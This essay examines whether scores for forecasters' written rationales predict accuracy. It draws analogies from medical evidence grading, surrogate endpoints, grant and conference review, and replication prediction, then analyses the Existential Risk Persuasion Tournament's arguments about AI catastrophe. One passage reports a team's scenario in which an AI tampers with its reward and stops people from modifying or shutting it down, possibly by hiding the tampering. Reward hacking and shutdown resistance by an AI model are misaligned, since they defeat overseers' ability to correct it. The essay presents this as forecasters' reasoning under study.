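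The software was more consistent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same rationales and agreed with GPT-4o 82% of the time about whether a pattern was present. This is well above chance, though judging whether a rationale mentions a deadline is easier than judging how useful it is. Using Gemini's scores instead of GPT-4o's lowered the correlation for single forecasts from 0.19 to 0.15 and raised the correlation for forecasters from 0.51 to 0.54. Two language models can also share a bias, as the human raters did.

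The instructions mattered more than the choice of model. Karvetski and colleagues normally asked for all sixty patterns at once. When they instead asked GPT-4o about one pattern at a time, on a sample of 500 rationales, only 60% of its scores stayed the same. GPT-4o answered "clearly" for 497 of the 500 when asked only whether the probability failed to match the rationale, but when it scored all the patterns together, it found at least some sign of a match in nearly every rationale. Anyone relying on the published validity should therefore use the same method, because different instructions may measure something different.

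### Why the link may not hold elsewhere

These figures are all correlations, so they don't show that the patterns make forecasts accurate. Knowledgeable people may simply write more concretely. If so, concrete writing would still predict accuracy as long as it went along with knowledge, but the two might not go together on a new kind of question.

The tournament's organisers had randomly assigned some forecasters to a short course in probability, which gives some evidence about cause. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who took the course with 199 who did not. The course increased five patterns, including statistical reasoning and reliance on facts, but the two groups were almost equally accurate, with average scores 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations below the norm. Other analyses of the tournament found that training did improve accuracy, so this sample may have missed a real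 benefit.

Forecasters in 2013 weren't writing to get a high score from a language model. Someone who writes about AI risk today can use one to add a base rate, tone down confident wording and address an objection without changing the probability. If people were rewarded for their reasoning scores and many of them did this, the scores would rise but would probably predict accuracy less well.

A rationale may also leave out the reasoning that produced the forecast. Some people pick a number by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. Others have good reasons but find them hard to put into words or don't have time to write them down. The software can score only the text, which in the tournament was often a sentence or two.

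Finally, every question covered only a few weeks or months. Over such a short period, it helps to notice how little time is left for something to change, and attention to timing had the second-largest positive weight in the formula for forecasters. The same habit may be useless or even misleading in a forecast about 2100, because more than seventy years remain for things to change.

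## What ratings of evidence and peer review show about quality scores

Doctors, grant panels and conference reviewers also judge the quality of work before anyone knows how it will turn out. Researchers have compared some of these judgements, sometimes years later, with what happened. The results help show when a quality score is reliable and when it is likely to mislead.

### Grades for medical evidence

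Medical guideline writers often grade evidence with a system called GRADE. Across all the studies of a treatment's effect, they consider the risk of bias, whether the results agree, how directly the studies address the question, how precise the estimate is, and whether some results went unpublished. They then choose one of four grades, which *Virological outcomes of third-line antiretroviral therapy in a global context*, a review of HIV treatments, defines roughly as follows.

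| Grade | What graders expect of further research |
|---|---|
| High | Very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate |
| Moderate | Likely to affect confidence, and may change the estimate |
| Low | Very likely to affect confidence, and likely to change the estimate |
| Very low | Any estimate is very uncertain |

A grade is therefore partly a forecast of what later studies will find, and they can prove it wrong. Gartlehner and colleagues (2016) tested such forecasts in *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low*. They chose treatment effects that a large body of research had eventually settled, graded the evidence available at earlier stages, and checked whether the early estimates had held up. The grades did little to distinguish estimates that held up from those that changed.

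This test has a similar validation gap. It could include only treatments that researchers later studied thoroughly, but guideline writers most need help with treatments that nobody will study again.

The choice of quality scale can also change which conclusion the best studies support. In *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis*, Jüni and colleagues (1999) used many published scales to score the same set of trials, which compared two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in surgical patients. On some scales, the trials rated high-quality found no difference between the drugs, and only the weaker trials favoured the newer one. On other scales, the high-quality trials favoured the newer drug and the weaker trials found no difference.

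Jüni and colleagues recommended examining important features of a trial one at a time, such as whether the people assessing patients knew who had received which drug. A reasoning score has the same weakness as a summary scale, because the result depends on how much weight each feature gets. The rationale for a 0.38% chance of extinction might score higher if base rates get the most weight, while the rationale for 3% might score higher if causal detail does.

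### What doctors ask of a proxy

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about, as blood pressure is used for strokes. Researchers use surrogates because the real outcome takes too long to arrive, which is also why people use reasoning scores.

The best-known failure comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s. After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, so doctors prescribed them hoping to prevent deaths. The trial's investigators first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned patients to stay on the drug or take a placebo. The patients on the drugs died more than twice as often, and the investigators stopped this part of the trial early.

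Extra beats were a sign of danger. But the drugs also affected the heart in other ways, and the harm from these effects outweighed the benefit of suppressing the beats.

Researchers now usually want two kinds of evidence before they trust a surrogate. The first is that patients with better readings have better outcomes, as patients with fewer extra heartbeats did. The second is that treatments that improve the reading also improve the outcome, preferably across many randomised trials. Blood pressure has broadly met both standards, since drugs that lower it more have tended to prevent more strokes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate should capture a treatment's entire effect on the outcome, a stricter condition that few surrogates meet.

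Reasoning scores correlate with accuracy at 0.19 and 0.51, but these correlations don't show whether raising the scores would improve forecasts. To test that, researchers would need to raise reasoning scores in a randomly chosen group and see whether its forecasts improved. The nearest attempts were in the Aggregative Contingent Estimation tournament, where rewarding forecasters for good process improved their rationales, as did teaching them probability, but neither clearly improved their forecasts.

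Two experiments are too few to be conclusive, and other analyses found that training did help. But the experiments are a reason to be cautious about rewarding people for high scores. Someone who only wants to compare existing rationales can rely more on the first kind of evidence, since the writers weren't trying to raise their scores.

### Grant scores and range restriction

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks panels of scientists to score grant applications. It then converts the scores to percentiles, where lower is better. Researchers who have compared these scores with later results seem to disagree about how informative the scores are.

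Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied more than 130,000 funded grants and found that grants with better peer review scores led to more publications and citations. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants that had scored at the 20th percentile or better, and found that scores within that group did a poor job of distinguishing more productive grants from less productive ones. *Research Funding*, an article that proposes awarding some grants by lottery, says these scores predict productivity scarcely better than chance. It adds that two earlier studies, of more than 400 applications at one NIH institute and 1,492 at another, also found that scores had little predictive power.

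Both findings can be true because of range restriction, which shrinks a correlation when researchers look only at cases with similar scores. Suppose that scores correlate at 0.50 with later success across all applications, and a funder keeps only the best-scoring tenth. If the scores follow a bell curve, this cuts their spread, measured by the standard deviation, to about 40% of what it was. Luck, staffing and unexpected technical problems still vary as much as before, so they now explain a larger share of the differences in success. If r is the original correlation and u is the fraction of the spread that remains, the new correlation is

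ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

With r at 0.50 and u at 0.40, this is 0.20/√0.79, or about 0.22. The reviewers are as good as before, but excellent applications are harder to tell from each other than from poor ones.

For the best-scoring fifth of applications, the range that Fang and colleagues studied, the spread of scores falls to about 47% of its full value, and a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.26. Range restriction could therefore hide much of a real link. But when funders can support only a small share of applications, panels have to choose among the strong ones, and the restricted correlation measures how well they can do that.

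Governments comparing serious forecasts of extinction face a similar problem. Suppose the tournament's correlation of 0.19 between quality scores and accuracy applied to extinction forecasts in general, but governments compared only careful rationales, whose scores varied 40% as much as usual. The correlation among those would be about 0.08. A reader who always chose the forecast with the higher score would then pick the more accurate one about 52% of the time, compared with 56% across the full range.

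Researchers also usually cannot find out how productive an unfunded project would have been. Li and Agha could study only funded grants, so even their larger sample left out most of the applications that panels scored poorly.

### What became of the papers at a conference

Conference review offers a better view of the low end, because authors often publish rejected papers elsewhere. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and had two separate committees review about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions. They reexamined the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

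The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. If they had chosen papers at random at the conference's usual acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on about 36%. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

To find out why, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper.

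After they removed differences in leniency, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share, which implies that two individual reviewers' scores would correlate at about 0.50. Average scores from three independent reviewers should then correlate at about 0.75, but the two committees' averages correlated at only 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other, which would make averaging less effective.

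Agreement would not have proved that the committees were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly. They add that if reviewers are bound to make mistakes, it helps somewhat if they make different ones, because the same type of paper will not lose out every time. A government that used a single language model to score every rationale would not have this protection.

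Cortes and Lawrence then compared reviewers' ratings of each submission with how often other papers had cited it. They used the logarithm of citations so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate the result.

| Rating | Papers | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Potential for major impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews | 414 accepted | 0.25 |
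| Quality | 680 rejected but later found online | 0.22 |

Quality scores had almost no relationship with later citations among accepted papers and a weak one among rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. Karvetski and colleagues found the same pattern for software that scores rationales.

Range restriction probably explains part of the difference, since the accepted papers were roughly the top quarter and their scores varied less. If scores follow a bell curve and the link with citations is equally strong throughout, the correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors lower, so reviewers may really have been worse at judging the best papers. The calculation is rough because committees did not decide by score alone and 584 rejected papers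 could not be traced.

Reviewers' confidence was the best predictor of citations, although nobody had designed the measure for that purpose. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear papers also attract more citations. A clearly written rationale could likewise receive a high reasoning score, but clarity does not directly affect whether a forecast comes true.

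Citations are also a questionable measure of success, because they reflect how much attention a paper received, which depends partly on fashion. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

### Reasons for expecting a study to replicate

Replication provides a clearer outcome, since another team repeats a study and sees whether it gets a similar result. SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, investigated whether people and software could predict how well published social science claims would hold up. One of its teams, the repliCATS project, asked small groups to read a claim, estimate the chance that it would replicate and write down their reasons. Group members then compared and discussed their answers before giving revised estimates.

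These judgements look much like forecasts with rationales. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), Wintle and colleagues compared them with the results of replications. Participants who gave a wider range of reasons tended to be more accurate. The more accurate participants were also more likely to mention the reported effect size and the research field's reputation, which can serve as a rough base rate.

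This supports the idea that written reasons contain information about accuracy, but the study covered few claims and people. The judges also had an advantage over anyone forecasting extinction, because they could read the original study, with its sample size and statistical results, and knew how similar studies had fared.

### Judging proposals for AI safety research

The case closest to forecasts about AI catastrophe is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether language models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was more useful, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the researchers.

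Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests miss. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from one to five. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements made with strong confidence but stayed close to chance for less confident ones.

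Baig and colleagues used transcripts to identify why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In another 23%, the researchers held different beliefs about the world, such as how future AI systems will behave, and in 21% they disagreed about how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. Discussion can reveal such differences but may not resolve them.

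For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Choosing pairs with large gaps removes the close calls, which has the opposite effect to range restriction. The 77% is therefore weak evidence of how often researchers would agree on two proposals of similar quality.

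The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question better, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on this. Hiding the question improved their results on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

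Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues see Fable 5's 69% as a sign that future models could close the gap with people.

The comparison between models and people needs care. In a LessWrong forum comment on *TASTE*, one reader calculates that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubts that this was enough for a considered opinion. Another points out that the researchers could discuss their judgements, while the models could not. One of the researchers behind the test replies that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of people who have discussed their judgements.

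How strictly a model judges can also depend on its prompt. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell good research ideas from bad ones. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B approved almost every proposal, so it correctly classified all of those that experts considered sound but only 5.4% of those they considered unsound. With a more aggressive prompt, it correctly classified 74.4% of the sound proposals and 55.6% of the unsound ones. Anyone using a model to discard weak rationales would need to check that it does reject them.

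### Which lessons apply to forecasts

Range restriction is a mathematical effect, so it affects reasoning scores as much as grant scores. The size of any particular correlation carries over much less well, because the judges, the material and what counts as success all differ.

| Case | What carries over to forecasts that never resolve | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Medical evidence | The choice of quality scale can change the conclusion | Researchers can often run another trial |
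| Grant applications | The difficult choices are among strong candidates, and many cases have no outcome | A grant's success depends partly on the money and staff it receives |
| Conference papers | Reviewers may spot weak work more easily than they rank good work | Reviewers belong to the community whose citations later measure success |
| Replication | Judges give both a probability and reasons | Another team can repeat the study, and similar studies provide a base rate |
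| AI safety proposals | Experts disagree partly because they expect different things of future AI | Judges choose the more useful proposal instead of estimating a probability |

Forecasting researchers could also apply the stricter test that doctors use for surrogates, at least on questions that resolve. They could randomly assign forecasters to different ways of improving their rationales, such as checklists, criticism from opponents or editing by a language model. If the methods that raised reasoning scores most also improved accuracy most, the case for rewarding high scores would be much stronger. Doctors are still cautious about relying on a surrogate for a new class of drug, which may affect the body in other ways. Similarly, results from tournament questions might not hold for questions about human extinction, which differ from those in any tournament at least as much as a new class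 of drug differs from older ones.

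## What forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued, and how quality was rewarded

Tournament rationales about diplomacy or oil prices are plentiful, but few people have written rationales about human extinction with money at stake. The main exception is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the probabilities of threats to humanity, explained their estimates in writing and spent months trying to persuade each other.

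### Who took part and what they did

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar reverses these totals, but also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.) Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, and the others worked on nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. The participants answered 59 questions, many with separate forecasts for several dates.

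*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's format and uses some of its results. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated the questions again and revised their forecasts. A fourth stage ended on 31 October. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

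*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the tournament's main report, says that the forecasters had by then exchanged millions of words and thousands of forecasts. Their largest disagreement was about AI.

### What the organisers paid for

In their call for volunteers, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, the organisers offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, to people who could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. They promised training in the guidelines the Good Judgment Project had taught its forecasters. Teams would also write explanations meant to change other people's views "in the right direction".

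Hadshar adds that there were prizes for good rationales, but neither Hadshar nor the call describes how the judges chose the winners. Any prize for a rationale about extinction by 2100 must have depended on something other than accuracy, such as readers' opinions of it or how much it persuaded them.

For forecasts beyond 2030, the organisers used a slightly different form of the reciprocal scoring that Karger and colleagues had tested on COVID-19 policies. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Their reciprocal scores depended on these predictions about others.

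Because the two answers are separate, a superforecaster who believes the risk of extinction is 3% can say so and still score well by predicting that other superforecasters will say 0.38%. However, the reciprocal score doesn't reward the superforecaster for judging the risk well. It gives people a reason to learn what others think, but whether they use what they learn in their own forecasts is up to them.

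### What the two groups forecast

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median probability of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, and their median for extinction was 0.38%. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%.

Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction. This is about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. These are ratios of medians, not answers that anyone gave, but they suggest that the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people, and much less about whether anyone would survive if it did.

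The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. But they gave nuclear weapons only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI.

The two groups disagreed less about how to allocate resources than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Their eightfold disagreement about probability may therefore matter less to a foundation making a small grant than to a government deciding whether to restrict AI.

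### The arguments on each side

Each team wrote a rationale summarising its members' arguments. Hadshar quotes nine of these teams and sorts their arguments about AI into six topics.

Much of the debate was about whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist soon enough to matter. Doubters thought that making existing models larger would not be enough and that researchers would need a new approach. They cited earlier predictions that had failed, and one team expected attackers to hold AI back by poisoning its training data or sabotaging server farms. Others replied that recent progress had been faster than most people predicted. There is already some evidence on these arguments. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but a commenter on Hadshar's post puts the cost of GPT-4 at about $60 million.

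Sceptics emphasised the practical difficulty of killing everyone. An AI would have to find people on small islands and in remote jungles, who pose no threat to it, while the world's armies tried to destroy it. Sceptics also argued that AI might improve defences, for example by speeding up vaccine design. The other side listed possible weapons, including engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and self-replicating nanobots, and pointed out that one careless developer might be enough.

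The two sides may partly have been putting the problem together differently. Suppose extinction requires four things to go wrong in turn, each with a 25% chance once the previous one has happened. The overall chance is

0.25⁴ ≈ 0.39%.

Now suppose there are ten independent routes to extinction, each with a 0.3% chance. The chance that at least one leads there is

1 − 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 3%.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a forecaster could arrive near the superforecasters' median by thinking of a series of obstacles, or near the experts' median by thinking of a list of dangers.

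Participants also disagreed about whether an AI would have any incentive to kill people. Sceptics saw no reason to expect ill intent, and one team thought an AI in search of resources would find far more of them in space. Others replied that an AI could endanger people without malice. It might prevent them from shutting it down, use up resources they need to survive, or harm them while fighting another AI. One team suggested that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better at low temperatures, but mistakenly listed this among the reasons for a lower forecast.

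The fourth topic was whether advanced AI would emerge suddenly. Some participants expected an AI to redesign itself repeatedly, becoming more capable each time, and noted that language models had already gained some abilities unexpectedly. Hadshar lists no arguments for gradual emergence, which would give people more time to notice problems and respond.

On misalignment, meaning AI with goals that conflict with human interests, the more optimistic participants expected safety research to keep growing and AI systems to help by monitoring each other. The pessimists thought safety research was falling behind, companies cared too much about profit, and people might get only a few chances to correct their mistakes.

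Finally, the teams discussed whether people would give AI control of dangerous systems. One team argued that nobody had a reason to let AI control nuclear weapons, because nuclear warfare involves delays that make very fast decisions useless. Another said that armed forces were already looking for ways to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack, which would lead them to rely more on AI. These claims are partly about what armed forces want now, so a reader could investigate them without waiting for 2100.

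### Three passages against four criteria

A reader can check whether a rationale contains a base rate, a causal chain, a source others can consult, and a statement of what would change the forecast. All four resemble patterns among the sixty that Karvetski and colleagues listed.

One team supported a low probability of extinction by counting people who would be hard to reach. It put the population of the Sahara at two million and the number of people in uncontacted tribes at about ten thousand, both above the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000. These figures are relevant, but they don't provide a base rate for how often isolated groups have survived disasters that destroyed the societies around them. The argument is stronger for an AI that hunts people down or wrecks the systems modern societies rely on than for one that makes the whole planet uninhabitable. It also has little bearing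 on the chance of a catastrophe, which accounts for most of the gap between the two groups.

Another team described step by step how AI could cause a disaster. An AI that tries to maximise a reward finds it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. People who notice will want to modify the AI or switch it off. The AI expects this and protects its reward by stopping them, probably with catastrophic results. This is the clearest causal chain of the three, but the team attributed it only to its own AI expert and, in this passage, gave no probability for any of the steps. The team also called stopping people "the only way" for the AI to protect its reward, when the AI might instead hide the tampering.

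The third passage is about safety research falling behind. In the 2022 round of a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind, forecasters underestimated AI's progress on most tests but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. The writer named the source and admitted that this was only one piece of evidence. But the passage leaves out most of the reasoning needed to get from one disappointing test result to human extinction.

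| Criterion | Remote populations | Tampering with the reward | Safety research falling behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | No, but gives relevant numbers | No | One comparison from one year |
| Causal chain | Partial | Clear, with one doubtful step | Mostly missing |
| Source | None | The team's own expert | A named contest |
| What would change the forecast | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

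Hadshar quotes only extracts, so the teams may have supplied some of the missing material elsewhere, but it would still be easy to give them too much credit. One team described an AI catastrophe as very unlikely given "the base rate", but the quoted sentence doesn't identify the past events it had in mind. A careful reader would ask what the rate was, but software that looks for statistical reasoning might reward the phrase alone.

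The last row of the table matters because it affects what we can learn from later events. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most did not. They may have expected such progress all along, or they may have been reluctant to admit a mistake. If they had stated in 2022 what would change their minds, it would have been easier to tell which.

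Nobody appears to have published systematic quality scores for the XPT rationales. The method that Karvetski and colleagues used on other tournaments would take little work to apply, but it suits the team rationales poorly. It relies heavily on whether a rationale matches the forecaster's probability, and a team rationale covers the arguments behind several different probabilities.

Scoring individual participants' rationales would be more useful, because researchers could compare what the same person wrote for short-range and long-range questions. If quality fell for more distant dates, this would support Karger and colleagues' suggestion that participants argued more one-sidedly about the distant future. Researchers would need to interpret the comparison carefully, because good evidence is also harder to find for long-range questions.

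### Better predictors of other people gave lower risks

The tournament has no outcomes or reasoning scores by which to single out forecasters, but it does have reciprocal scores. Hadshar uses these to compare each group's median with the median of its best-scoring fifth.

| Group | People | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2050 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
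| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 16 | 1.82% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 29–30 | 12% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI experts with the best reciprocal scores | 5 | 3% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The best predictors in both groups thought extinction less likely than their colleagues did. Counting only the best predictors among the experts lowers the median for extinction by 2100 from 3% to 0.24%, which is below the figure for all superforecasters. The gap between the groups also shrinks, from about eightfold to less than threefold. A government that trusted these 21 people would have less reason to worry about which group to believe, since both medians are well below 1%.

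The best predictors among the superforecasters gave catastrophe almost the same probability as the others did, but thought it much less likely to lead to extinction. Their probability of extinction was about 5% of their probability of catastrophe, compared with 18% for superforecasters in general. They may have given more weight to the difficulty of reaching every remote settlement, but we can't tell their reasons from the scores.

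Hadshar says that giving these forecasters more weight would make sense if skill at predicting other people's forecasts correlates with accuracy on long-range questions. Some evidence suggests that it correlates with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the same is true of questions that run to 2100.

Superforecasters scored better than experts overall because they were better at predicting what other superforecasters would say. The two groups were about equally good at predicting what experts would say. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may only reflect knowing what their friends would say.

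This can't fully explain why the best predictors among the experts also gave low probabilities. But people often assume others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that participants who were especially worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. An expert who agreed with the superforecasters would have found their answers easier to guess, whether or not the superforecasters were right. With only five experts in the top fifth, one or two unusual people could also change the median considerably.

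### How good the discussion was

Reciprocal scores and rationales are more informative if participants took the debate seriously. In comments that readers collected under Hadshar's post, several participants described a very uneven debate. One, who believes the organisers counted them as a superforecaster without good reason, said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. A member of that group held that humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another participant said they had seen people contradict themselves by giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

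People who had a bad experience are more likely to write about it, and these participants saw only parts of the tournament. Their examples still illustrate what a reasoning score could do. Software could easily catch the contradiction about dates, and no one would need a view about AI to exclude such answers.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the first round of persuasion was probably moderately productive, but that most of the benefit came in the first couple of weeks of discussions that lasted nearly three months. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

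One conversation shows what this might have achieved. A participant thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey directed them to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical work on causation, and they came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that this person had similar doubts that the two never discussed. A rationale can leave out the objection that matters most to its author, and scoring the rationale's quality would not reveal that objection.

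The Unjournal, an organisation that arranges public evaluations of research, published two reviews of the tournament's main report in 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *Deep Analysis*, an unverified AI-written comparison of the evaluation with the later journal article, lists the reviewers' main concerns, including a lack of training, the choice of experts, the statistical methods, the loss of participants during the tournament and the possible influence of earlier forecasts that the organisers displayed. The last two affect how much anyone could learn from scoring the rationales, though none of the listed concerns is about the rationales' quality.

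According to the same comparison, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished all four stages, so 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, compared with 51% of the experts. The experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject or confident in their views. If so, rationales from the later stages would be a poor sample of what experts in general would write.

The displayed forecasts may have anchored participants, keeping them too close to numbers they had just seen. A commenter on Hadshar's post notes that the background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The experts' median was close to that, at 3%. Another participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that the material held forecasts down instead. It mentioned the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10%, and people may have been reluctant to go above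 a figure that already seemed extreme.

In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers changed the example probabilities and asked for odds instead of percentages. The tournament participants had thought about the subject much more, so the effect on them was probably smaller. But if some of them took their probability from the examples and then looked for arguments to support it, a score for those arguments would be little evidence of how they had reached the number.

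In the passages of the 2025 article that *Deep Analysis* quotes, the organisers say it may have been a mistake not to keep participants anonymous after the first stage, because people change their minds more easily when they have not committed themselves in public. They suggest that the next tournament encourage or require anonymous forecasts throughout.

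## Whether judges can rate arguments about AI catastrophe apart from their own beliefs

Most people qualified to score the XPT rationales already have a view about AI. If they rate arguments higher when they believe the conclusions, a tendency psychologists call belief bias, the scores will depend partly on who does the scoring.

### Logic and belief

Suppose that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, though hardly anyone believes this. Everyone believes that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but this doesn't follow, because both premises could still be true if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

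In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave students arguments like these, mostly inside short passages written like news articles. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and decide whether the conclusion followed. The table shows the percentage who said it followed.

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
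|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8 | 13 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted 92% of believable conclusions whether or not the argument was valid. They paid more attention to logic when they disbelieved the conclusion, accepting 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones. Evans and colleagues consider the possibility that people accept a conclusion they agree with without checking the argument, and look for mistakes only when they disagree.

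The instructions for the third experiment placed more emphasis on telling students to answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed from the passage. Students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so telling judges to set their beliefs aside is unlikely to be enough.

Looking at the premises helped in some cases. In the second experiment, 48 of the students explained their answers aloud. When a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion, 24 of the 25 students who mentioned both premises accepted it, compared with 5 of the 23 who did not. But when an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, 13 of the 17 who mentioned both premises wrongly accepted it. Some of them may have decided first and then used the premises to justify their answer.

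### Judging evidence

Rationales about AI mostly involve weighing evidence, which leaves more room for opinion than solving a logic puzzle does. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 Stanford students two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. Half of the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Only one study found a deterrent effect. For some students, the researchers swapped the methods behind the two findings.

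On a scale from −8 to 8, students who supported the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found a deterrent effect 1.5 and the quality of the study that found none −1.6. Opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3. Each group gave the higher rating to the study that agreed with its view, a pattern called biased assimilation. Both groups also said that the two studies together had strengthened their original views.

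When researchers repeated the experiment online in 2014, supporters and opponents again preferred the study they agreed with. But the researchers also randomly varied which evidence people read, and both sides' views shifted toward the evidence they read. People can therefore rate an argument unfairly low and still learn from it.

Experts show this bias too. Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics how they would react if a research team announced new evidence, and randomly varied which side the evidence favoured. The experts were strongly sceptical only of results that conflicted with their views, according to *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, a blog post about this 1999 research. A government choosing a panel to judge rationales would probably pick people much like these experts.

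### When it is reasonable to doubt an argument because of its conclusion

In 1993 the psychologist Jonathan Koehler found that scientists judged research to be better when it agreed with their beliefs. He argued that this might be defensible, because a surprising result is more likely than an expected one to come from a faulty study. Similarly, if a proof ends by showing that 1 equals 2, a reader can be sure it contains a mistake before finding one.

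Here is a simple example. Half of all arguments about AI risk are sound and half are flawed. Sound arguments conclude that the risk is high only if it really is. Flawed arguments conclude this half the time, whatever the truth. Let h be a judge's prior, the probability the judge gives to "the risk is high" before reading anything. The judge then learns that an argument concludes that the risk is high. The probability that it is sound is

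0.5h / (0.5h + 0.25) = h / (h + 0.5).

The numerator is the chance that an argument is sound and reaches this conclusion, and the 0.25 is the chance that an argument is flawed and reaches it. For an argument that the risk is low, 1 − h replaces h.

| Prior that the risk is high | Chance that an argument for high risk is sound | Chance that an argument for low risk is sound | Belief in high risk after reading the argument for it |
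|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 66% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 99% | 66% | 2% | 99.7% |

All three judges reason perfectly, but if they reported the figures in the middle two columns as reasoning scores, a government would learn only what the judges already believed.

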